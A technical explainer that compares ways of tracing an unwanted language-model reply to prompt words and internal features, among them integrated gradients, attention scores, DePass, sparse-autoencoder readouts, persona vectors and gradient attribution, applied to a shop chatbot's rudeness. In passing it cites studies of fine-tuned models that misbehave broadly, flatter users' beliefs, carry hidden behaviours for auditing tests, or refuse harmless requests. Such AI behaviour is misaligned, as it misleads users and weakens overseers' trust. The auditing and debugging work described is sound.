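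The baseline is a more practical problem for language. An image can fade to black, but no word lies halfway between "blunt" and a row of zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models never learn to treat a zero embedding as missing information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked words, so it has a symbol for missing information that can serve as a baseline. The shop's model very likely has no such symbol.

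People still use the method on prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applied it, with 50 steps, to two Phi-3 models that had to label prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The scores show which tokens push the model towards the "Evaluation" label. To reduce noise, the paper discarded tokens that appeared fewer than three times. The method suits a one-word answer much better than a rude paragraph, because with one word the output to explain is the difference between two logits.

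### Attention weights

Scoring words by attention seems to take even less work, since the forward pass already computes the attention weights. The usual method uses the weights at the last position, where the model predicts the next token, either from the last layer or averaged over all layers.

A large attention weight can mislead because the vector that the head copies may be tiny, or later layers may ignore it. A large weight on a comma may also reflect the sentence whose information has collected there. In addition, the weights at the last position are the same whichever next word one wants to explain. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The capital of France is". Average attention gives "France" a score of 0.14 as an explanation for both "Paris" and "known", two possible next words. The highest score, 0.30, goes to the marker at the start of the text.

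In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) review attempts to fix the flaws in using attention weights to score words. One method multiplies each weight by the size of the vector that the head copies. Another, attention rollout, combines the weights of successive layers, so that a word gets credit for information that travelled through other tokens. Neither method makes the score depend on the output. Other methods do this by combining attention with the gradient of the chosen word's logit, or by dividing the logit backwards through the layers using fixed rules, as layer-wise relevance propagation does. One could also learn how much each head should count by fitting its attention weights to the measured effects of deleting words, but this requires some reruns of the model.

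### DePass

Hong and colleagues split the forward pass itself into parts. They run the model once as usual and save all the attention weights and neuron activations. Then they run it again with the activation at every position divided into one part per prompt token. At the start, each position contains only its own token's part. Attention then moves the parts between positions, using the saved weights. When a neuron adds something to the running total, DePass divides this among the tokens according to how strongly each one's part matches the neuron's detector. At the last position, the logit of word $y$ is

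$$z_y = \mathbf{w}_y \cdot \mathbf{x} = \sum_{m} \mathbf{w}_y \cdot \mathbf{x}_m$$

where $\mathbf{x}_m$ is the part that came from token $m$ and $\mathbf{w}_y$ is the direction the model uses to score $y$. The token scores add up exactly to the logit. For "Paris", "capital" gets 8.94 and "France" 5.06. For "known", "France" falls to 1.80.

On Llama-2-13b, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing those chosen by gradients or attention. This held for factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and for sentences in which the model must pick the right person's name. Keeping only the top tokens gave about equally good results for the methods, with attention slightly ahead.

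DePass can also trace a probe's signal back to the words it came from. Llama-2-7b answered 58% of a set of factual questions correctly, but only 10% when the prompt included a false statement. Masking the tokens on which probes detected untruthfulness raised accuracy to 26%. Masking the same number of tokens to which DePass traced that signal raised it to 43%. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that the words where a concept shows up are often not the best ones to remove.

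Two choices in DePass could make its scores misleading. The first is its rule for dividing a neuron's output, which is a heuristic. Hong and colleagues also tried two other rules. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 65% and 59% under those rules, compared with 81% under their own. The scores add up to the logit under all three rules, so an exact total isn't evidence that the division is right. The second choice is to hold the attention weights fixed, so if "stay on your guard" makes the shop's model attend more to the demand for bluntness, DePass attributes the effect to the demand.

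Jantsch and colleagues later tested it against the other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens' embeddings with zeros and measured how much of the right answer's probability remained, then measured it again with only the highest-scoring tokens kept. The figures below are the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
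|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' own method | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain average attention beats DePass in every column. Rollout was meant to improve on average attention but does much worse. I don't think these results vindicate attention as a way to score words.

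A method that gives the same scores for every answer has no disadvantage here, because each prompt has a single answer to explain. It would be much less useful for explaining why the shop's assistant was rude rather than helpful.

### The randomisation checks

Researchers first questioned heat maps in work on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a method for debugging a model should give different results when the model has learned something different. In their first test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they trained a classifier on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

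When the model's weights were randomised, plain gradients changed a great deal, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, hardly changed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. With several blocks of layers randomised, the bird in the picture was still visible in their scores, although the rank correlation between the old and new scores, counting their signs, had dropped to about zero. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture stays visible whatever the gradients are. With text, the equivalent risk is probably that tokens with large embeddings get large scores regardless of what the model has learned.

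The checks can rule a method out, but passing them doesn't show that its scores are right. Defenders of the methods also dispute the failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients do respond to random weights. So the checks are a strong objection to judging heat maps by eye, but a weaker objection to integrated gradients.

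### The impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what can be concluded from a score about how the model behaves near the actual input. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which is generally true of neural networks.

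Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses, for example that increasing an input raises the output or that it lowers it. Then, for any decision rule,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are the rule's chances of being right in the worst case under each hypothesis. A coin flip also achieves 1. The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. If the output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the actual input, the score is 0.5, whether the output is rising, flat or falling at that point.

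A defender can reply that a developer who wants to delete a sentence needs to know the effect of moving to the baseline, not of making tiny changes nearby. The score gives that effect exactly for one word, but may not for several, because the words can act together. A defender can also reply that the theorem concerns the worst possible model, and trained models may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, so they ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data, and the theory guarantees that they work for small enough changes. None of these experiments used language models, on which integrated gradients often beats random scores, as the table above shows.

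They recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly, which amounts to editing the input and rerunning the model. The guarantee requires many queries. In one example with ten pixels, detecting whether the model is sensitive to them more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000.

### Recent tests on language models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention and gradient scores with chance on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and checked whether this preserved the model's original answer better than keeping each of 50 random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, the chosen tokens did worse than random ones more often than not, and 14 of those 18 involved gradients. For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", attention picked out "gorgeous"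 and "seductive", while the gradient picked out "a" and "movie".

The test results also depend on how words are removed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama-3.2 beat random selections 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but only 43% of the time when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. The baseline problem therefore also affects the test used to judge the methods.

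Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another flaw in such tests. On one popular measure, random scores came second out of eight methods, ahead of integrated gradients, because they kept about four times as many words. With the number of words held equal, no method was clearly best at finding a set of words sufficient for the output, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. This is discouraging for a developer who wants a short list of the words responsible. New methods keep appearing, such as those in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) and *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), but each tends to outperform others mainly in the paper that introduces it.

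In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the closest test to real debugging, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They found the first token at which each answer went wrong and used a form of relevance propagation to explain why the model preferred it to a better token. Swapping in the better token had to put the answer back on track. Only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, had a pair of tokens that met their criteria, and the heat maps were informative for only some of those. Rudeness may be even harder to explain this way, because it often builds up over a whole reply and no single token is the mistake.

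### What a heat map leaves out

Even accurate scores can be hard to interpret. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found the largest scores mostly on spaces, punctuation and words from the question. Almost 30% of indents scored in the top 5%. The paper suggests that important information passes through these tokens, but a high score on an indent doesn't show what that information is.

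The same difficulty remains when the scores fall on meaningful words. Suppose the shop's heat map is darkest on "stay on your guard". The model may have inferred from the sentence that this customer is probably lying, or it may have picked up a generally hostile tone. The heat map would look the same in both cases. In the first, the developer could keep the warning and limit it to refund requests. In the second, she would need to rewrite it in a friendlier way.

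## Reading which features are active on each word

A readout of the model's features could help the developer choose between these two explanations, because it names a concept for each highlight. A dishonesty feature active on "stay on your guard" would suggest that the model made an inference about the customer, while a contempt feature would suggest a hostile tone. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaving models often depend on answering questions such as which contextual factors drove a model's decisions.

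In the simplest form of the proposal, the developer runs the model once and records how strongly each feature is active on each token of the prompt. The developer then highlights the tokens where a worrying feature is strongly active.

### From one run to a highlighted prompt

She first has to choose a layer. People usually read from the middle of the model, as Templeton and colleagues did because they expected to find abstract concepts there. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) searched every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model for features related to personality and selected features from layers 6 to 13 of 32. Earlier layers can make the relevant words easier to find, since attention has had fewer chances to mix information from different tokens. But the concept may not have formed yet, as in the Tylenol experiment.

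The SAE then turns the activation on each token into a list of feature strengths. The shop's system prompt has about 50 tokens. If each token activates nearly 300 features, as in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, she gets up to 15,000 readings, which is far too many to look through.

*AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods, includes a tool that reduces the number of features to read. The tool takes activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and keeps the 50 strongest features on each token. A smaller language model then discards features that seem to be about syntax or other low-level patterns, and scores how coherent each token's remaining features are as a group. The tool drops tokens that score below 0.4.

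A filter like this can discard a useful feature. Zhang and colleagues found a feature for conscientiousness that was active in 347 of 500 sentences describing conscientious reactions and in only 31 of 500 describing the opposite, but 86% of its strongest activations were on full stops. Someone who looked only at the highlighted tokens could easily label the feature "end of sentence" and filter it out.

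She also needs to decide how strong a reading must be to count. Templeton and colleagues had a language model judge about 1,000 readings for each of four features, which they had picked for being easy to interpret. The strong readings all matched the feature's label well, but the weak ones were less specific. For example, a feature for bridges, tunnels and other transport infrastructure was weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which holes to use. Setting weak readings to zero removes many of these doubtful matches. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring the opposite error, where the concept is in the text but the feature is off. So if no hostility feature is active on the demand for bluntness, that is only weak evidence that the demand is harmless.

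The features' labels also need checking. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by asking a language model to predict from the label how strongly the feature is active on a set of documents. Its instructions for the model that writes the labels explain that some features are active on a few specific words, while others are active on most of a sentence about the feature's subject. The second kind can highlight a whole sentence without picking out any word in it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces autoencoders that avoid the labelling step by describing an activation directly in text.

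The table below shows invented readings of the kind the bicycle shop's developer might see. Each reading is a percentage of the highest strength the feature reached while its SAE was being trained, because different features have raw strengths on different scales. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, publishes these maximum values for some open models.

| Token | Feature label | Strength |
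|---|---|---|
| "blunt" | tactless honesty | 45% |
| "lie" | deliberate deception | 70% |
| full stop after "guard" | distrust of people's motives | 40% |
| "insult" | insults and verbal abuse | 85% |
| marker before the reply | talking down to someone | 30% |

The highest reading is on the sentence that forbids insults, which she should probably keep. The reading on the full stop is more useful, because it suggests that the warning about refunds has led the model to treat customers in general as untrustworthy. She could limit the warning to refund requests, collect another 30 replies and see whether the hostility falls. The heat map in the last section gave her no reason to try this edit before any other.

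Because information in the model travels only from earlier words to later ones, the readings on the system prompt are the same for every customer. If the developer runs the same question 30 times, every reading in the table is also the same for the 12 hostile replies and the 18 polite ones. The readout therefore has no sampling noise, and it takes no more computation for an insult that appears once in a thousand replies than for one that appears in 40% of them. But the readings don't show which features are connected to the hostile replies, so the developer makes that connection herself when she decides which features look worrying.

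### Finding causes nobody thought of

Editing a prompt tests a cause that someone already suspects, while reading the active features can suggest one. In the example of the comedy that the word "hooked" turned dark, a feature for addiction would presumably be active on that word, if the model's dictionary has one. A developer who saw "addiction" highlighted in the prompt for a light-hearted story would know what to change first.

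Features can also connect failures whose prompts share no words. Suppose the shop has 200 rude replies to 200 differently worded questions. Scoring the words in each question would produce 200 lists with little in common, but the same feature might be active in most of the questions. The developer could compare how often each feature is active in questions that got rude replies and in questions that got polite ones, then look at the features that differ most.

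Zhang and colleagues used this kind of count to find their personality features. For each of five traits, they collected 500 pairs of sentences, each pair about one situation. In one pair, someone needs reassurance after a break-up, and the speaker either offers "warm, empathetic support" or prefers logic to emotional comfort. They counted a feature as active in a sentence if it was active on any token. They kept a feature as a candidate if the number of sentences it was active in differed by at least 80 between the two sides of the pairs, and it was active in at least 20% of the sentences on one side.

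They then had a language model rewrite the sentences with different words and grammar. Before the rewriting, the feature they selected for agreeableness was active in 202 agreeable sentences and 45 disagreeable ones. Afterwards, it was active in 224 and 64. The neuroticism feature lost more of its selectivity, with the corresponding figures going from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101. So these features respond to more than particular words, although the test sentences describe people's reactions far more openly than most system prompts would.

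The agreeableness feature was often strongest on "gently" and "empathy", but the most common token among its strongest readings was "and". In the shop's prompt, a similar feature could be strongest on the "and" in "Be blunt and do not pad your answers". The developer would then have to ignore the token and read the label and the surrounding sentence.

Comparing counts across a large dictionary of features also produces false alarms. Suppose a feature is active in 20% of questions, whatever the reply. In a comparison of 50 questions that got rude replies with 50 that got polite ones, the feature has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of appearing at least 30 percentage points more often in the first group. With 100,000 such features, about 14 would look suspicious by chance. The usual precaution is to choose features on one part of the data and test them on the rest. Even a real difference doesn't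 guarantee that a feature affects the model's behaviour. Psychologists who checked 723 of Zhang and colleagues' candidate features judged that steering worked properly for only 138.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The best example of using feature readouts to explain an unwanted output is a study of made-up facts in model outputs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and public SAEs trained on every layer.

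The researchers took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked the model to complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest. This sorting isn't perfect, since a model can guess a fact correctly without knowing the name.

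For each feature $k$, they measured how often it was active on unknown and known names, and took the difference:

$$\text{score}_k = f_k^{\text{unknown}} - f_k^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that was active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four scores, so a feature that was active only on obscure footballers would have ranked low. To find features for known names, they reversed the subtraction. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. They used half of the names to choose features and held back 40% for testing.

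Some features were active almost exclusively on known names or almost exclusively on unknown ones. The known names included "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown ones included the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". In the 2-billion-parameter model, the features separated the two groups better in each successive layer up to about the ninth, with little change after that. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often, as expected.

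To test whether the features affect the model's behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the small model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model refused some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it refused almost all of them, for all four types of name. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. It led the model to say that a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown was born on August 1, 1994, after the unmodified model had refused to give a birth date. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline to say where LeBron James, a real player, was born.

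However, Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, so this experiment can't show how much the feature matters at its normal strength. They got more convincing evidence on that point by changing the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so this direction does seem to affect whether the model refuses in normal use. Results for the larger Gemma model and for Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

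A plausible mechanism involves certain attention heads that look up facts by copying information from the name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it, and strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more.

If a model invents a player's birth date, a heat map and a feature readout would probably both highlight the player's name, since little else in the question could matter. But the readout could also show that a "known" feature was active on an obscure name, which would suggest that the model had mistaken it for a familiar one. The developer could then supply the missing facts in the prompt, or tell the model to look up names before answering.

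Ferrando and colleagues read the features on the last token of each name, because early attention heads gather the whole name there. For the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men", they read the features on "Men", although "20" is the token that makes the title unfamiliar. It is easy to see which words belong to a name, but a feature active on a full stop in a system prompt could come from any of several earlier sentences, so its source would be harder to find. The shop's developer also doesn't know in advance which position to read or what distinction to look for, as the researchers did.

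The SAEs in this study were trained on the base model, before its chat training, but their features still controlled the chat model's refusals. *AuditBench* likewise uses an existing SAE for the standard version of Llama to read the features of its modified models. If this works in general, a developer who has adapted an open model won't have to train a new SAE to read its features.

### Scores for the whole prompt

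Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that a chat model was about to answer wrongly. This time they read the features on the last token before the reply, where information from the whole question collects. In a small Gemma chat model, one feature was usually stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and on reports that a fire's cause is still under investigation.

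If the model gets one question wrong and another right, this feature is stronger on the first about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could serve as a warning that an answer needs checking. But the reading applies to the whole question, so it couldn't be used to find which words had confused the model.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, give a similar reading for character traits without an SAE. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait to start. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study then answers questions with each prompt. The persona vector $\mathbf{p}$ is the studied model's average activation over the replies that show the trait, minus its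 average over those that don't. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this procedure to 240 traits, including "acerbic", which is close to what the shop's developer wants to find.

The score of a new prompt is

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation on the prompt's last token. The idea is that this score predicts the trait in the reply before the model has written anything. The correlation that Sofroniew and colleagues found between emotion strengths before and during the reply supports it to some extent. But it compares two readings from inside the model, and a developer cares about what customers see.

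In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) applied persona vectors to system prompts. They built a website where people design a chatbot, based on a small Llama model, and see its trait scores. To check the scores, they had another language model write 25 system prompts for each of eight traits, asking for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. They chose the layer that did best on this measure, so these figures are probably slightly too high.

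This check shows that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, but not that they predict the replies. That is a harder test, because the shop's developer never asked for hostility. Karny and colleagues also ran a study in which 80 people designed chatbots for emotional support. The participants' expectations differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, but those expectations were wrong only if the scores are accurate. Participants who saw the scores trusted their chatbots more but didn't revise their prompts more often than the others.

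A persona score describes the whole prompt, so a developer couldn't tell from a high hostility score which sentence to change. She could delete each sentence in turn and measure how far the score falls, which takes one pass through the model per edit and doesn't require generating replies. But Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a deletion could change the score just by shortening the prompt. Replacing each sentence with a neutral one of similar length should give a fairer comparison. She would still have to check the most promising edit by counting hostile replies.

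### Single neurons as detectors

Unlike SAEs, probes and persona vectors, a model's neurons can be used without any preparation. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number for each token, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the running total. Researchers long considered neurons too hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, but some now argue that neurons could replace SAEs.

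Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons can detect harmful text without any training. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automatically written descriptions, and what each neuron contributes to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or for passages with a similar meaning, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

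A keyword search for hostility would miss "Stay on your guard" in the shop's prompt because the phrase contains no hostile word, but a neuron that responds to meaning might detect it. Explaining a harmful reply is still harder than detecting harmful text, because the sentence that causes a rude reply may itself be polite.

A neuron is useful for this only if its description is accurate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, since a description like "rude remarks" would rule out most of it. The shop's developer has the harder task of distinguishing rudeness from bluntness.

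A second test is closer to what a word-by-word display requires. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted for each token from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. So the descriptions capture a good deal of what these neurons do on individual tokens, at least when the neurons are strongly active.

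If the developer already knows she is looking for hostility, Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that she should label some examples and train a probe. Neurons and SAE features are more useful before that, when she has a collection of bad replies and doesn't know what the prompts that produced them have in common.

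## Estimating how much each feature raised the unwanted output

A feature can be strongly active on a prompt without affecting the reply. The highest of the bicycle shop's readings was for the insult feature, on the sentence that forbids insults, but the reading didn't show whether the feature made the rude reply more or less likely. Many researchers therefore rank features by their estimated effect on the output.

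*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of how far the two rankings can differ. Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks features by how their activity varies with the answer put one feature first and another 23rd. Removing the first-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. A single backward pass predicted both results closely. The researchers picked this example for its contrast, so it may not be typical.

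### From an ablation to a score

The score that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used at OpenAI starts from an ablation. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a bad reply, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to that exact text, so a higher $L$ means a less likely reply. Let $a_t$ be the activation on prompt token $t$ at a middle layer, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. The product $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation points in that direction. The ablation replaces it with $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The loss then changes by

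$$\Delta L = L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

If this is positive, the reply is less likely without the feature, so the feature contributed to it.

An exact measurement takes one run of the model for each feature on each token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a dictionary of 2 million features, so the shop's system prompt of about 50 tokens would need 100 million runs. They estimate all of these effects from one backward pass, which gives $g_t$, the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. The product $g_t \cdot d_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the feature gets stronger on that token. The ablation changes the feature by $(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i$. Multiplying the rate by the change gives the score:

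$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

The first factor, with its minus sign, is how much the reply's log-probability rises for each unit of the feature. The second is how much more active the feature is on this token than on an average one. A score of 2 means the ablation should lower the log-probability by about 2, which would make the reply about seven times less likely. This calculation is gradient times input again, applied to features in the middle of the model instead of the words' embeddings. It is also inaccurate when the output is saturated, though integrated gradients can partly correct this.

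Using the average as a baseline lets the score count a missing concept as a cause. Suppose a friendliness direction makes the rude reply less likely and is weaker than average on "blunt". Then $g_t \cdot d_i$ is positive and the excess activation is negative, so the score is positive. This seems right, since part of being blunt is leaving out friendly phrases. If the baseline were zero and the developer used the SAE's own feature strengths, any feature that was off would score zero.

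For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the SAE's encoder and use only the feature's direction. But 2 million directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so a feature may get a high score because its direction is close to that of the feature the model is actually using.

### Comparing a bad reply with a good one

Much of what makes a rude reply likely has nothing to do with rudeness. Features for tyres and for the English language make the polite reply more likely too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing remove this shared part by scoring a good reply to the same prompt and subtracting. The prompt comes before both replies, so its activations are the same in both cases and only the gradients differ. With $g_t$ for the bad reply and $g'_t$ for the good one, the difference is

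$$-\bigl((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

If a tyre feature adds 3 to the log-probability of both the rude reply and the polite one, its score is zero. If a contempt feature adds 2 to the log-probability of the rude reply and subtracts 1 from that of the polite one, its score is 3.

The subtraction estimates which features made rudeness more likely relative to politeness. This lets the developer connect the readings on her prompt to the hostility, which a plain readout can't do. Any one pair of replies also differs in length and wording, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the difference over many prompts and pairs.

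### Features that could cause an output and features that did

A gradient alone shows which features would make an output more likely if they were stronger, which can include features that are not active on the prompt. Multiplying the gradient by the excess activation removes those features, because a feature at its average level scores zero whatever its gradient.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses the gradient alone to study what leads a small Gemma chat model to refuse a request. Earlier research had found a single direction in such models that is strong when the model refuses. The researchers measured this direction at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt, and calculated how sensitive it was to each feature at layer 5. For the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features had labels such as sexual content, sexual violence and domination. When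 the researchers added the sexual content feature to the model's activations on this prompt, the model refused on the grounds that it could not generate sexually explicit content.

If a model refuses an innocent question about hugging, these results suggest that it may have taken the question as sexual. But this model answered the original prompt with friendly advice, so although the features could have caused a refusal, there was none to explain. To explain an actual refusal, we would also need to know which of these features were active.

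The researchers chose prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance because they suspected that, on a prompt the model already refuses, the refusal signal would be saturated and its gradient would carry little information. Attribution would have the same problem, since it uses the same kind of gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing probably reduced this problem by using prompts that led to bad replies on some runs and good ones on others. They also recommend scoring replies the model itself wrote. If someone else wrote the reply, the model may never have been likely to produce it, in which case the prompt contains little that would cause it.

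### OpenAI's two case studies

The first case study examined the model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more widely. Many of the highest-ranked features in the 35 pairs of replies pointed towards words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The second case study examined a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and for this Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 148 pairs and again kept the top 100 features.

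They compared this ranking with one based on activity, which took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with the features from both lists, subtracting each one from the misbehaving model to see whether it behaved better and adding it to the well-behaved model to see whether it behaved worse. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution had an effect, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also needs only one model, so the shop's developer can use it even though she has no polite version of her model for comparison.

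*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) gives further reason to doubt the activity ranking. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on bad medical advice and looked for features that had become stronger on the last token of the prompt. From the top 200 of 131,072 features in each model, they selected ten that seemed related to misbehaviour. Removing these ten made misaligned replies much less common but did not eliminate them. However, the same features had also become considerably stronger in models trained on good data, so a rise in activity is poor evidence that a feature causes bad behaviour, even when the feature does contribute to it.

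In OpenAI's two studies, the same feature ranked first by attribution. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other feature in either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text. But in ordinary text, it is most active on long political arguments. Someone who saw only those texts would probably label it "political argument" and would have little reason to suspect that it makes a model agree with its users.

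Steering is an imperfect test of whether a feature caused a particular set of replies. Adding the provocative feature to a well-behaved model shows that the feature can cause bad behaviour, which is closer to what a gradient measures. Subtracting it from the misbehaving model is better evidence, but can push the feature well below its usual level. A more direct test would set the feature to its average on the original prompts and count the remaining bad replies.

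### Keeping the token index

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's averages over the whole prompt identify features but not words. To find words, a developer has to keep the index $t$ and look at the scores one token at a time. Here are some invented numbers for a contempt feature on three tokens of the shop's prompt, for one rude reply:

| Token | Gradient term $g_t \cdot d_i$ | Excess activation $(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i$ | Score |
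|---|---|---|---|
| "blunt" | −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| "guard" | −0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| marker before the reply | −1.2 | 3 | 3.6 |

The average score is about 2.2, so the developer can conclude that the contempt feature contributed to the reply. A readout of the feature's activity would have highlighted "blunt", but the highest score is on the marker, which she can't reword. The marker is a formatting token with no content of its own, where information from the rest of the prompt tends to collect.

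The score for "blunt" covers only the influence that leaves that position after the chosen layer. Any influence "blunt" had on the marker in earlier layers is included in the marker's 3.6, so the lower score for "blunt" doesn't mean that the word mattered less. A developer could score an earlier layer, where less information has moved between positions, but the contempt feature may not have formed there.

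She should also avoid adding up scores from different layers. Adding the scores from layer 10 to those from layer 20, for example, would count much of the same influence twice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a related score, calculated separately for each layer, token and feature. It states that these scores add up to the total effect when all of the influence passes through the chosen set of features and no member of the set is downstream of another. The features at one layer of the residual stream, on every token, meet both conditions if the set also includes the SAE's reconstruction errors.

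Noise is the other difficulty, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged over tokens partly to reduce it, which loses the position of each effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid some of this loss by treating prompts differently according to whether their tokens line up. They look for a circuit, a small set of features and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Each node in the circuit is one feature, or one reconstruction error, on one token. When all the prompts follow a template, they average each node's effect over the prompts and keep its position. When the prompts differ in structure, they first add up each feature's effects over all positions, which discards the position.

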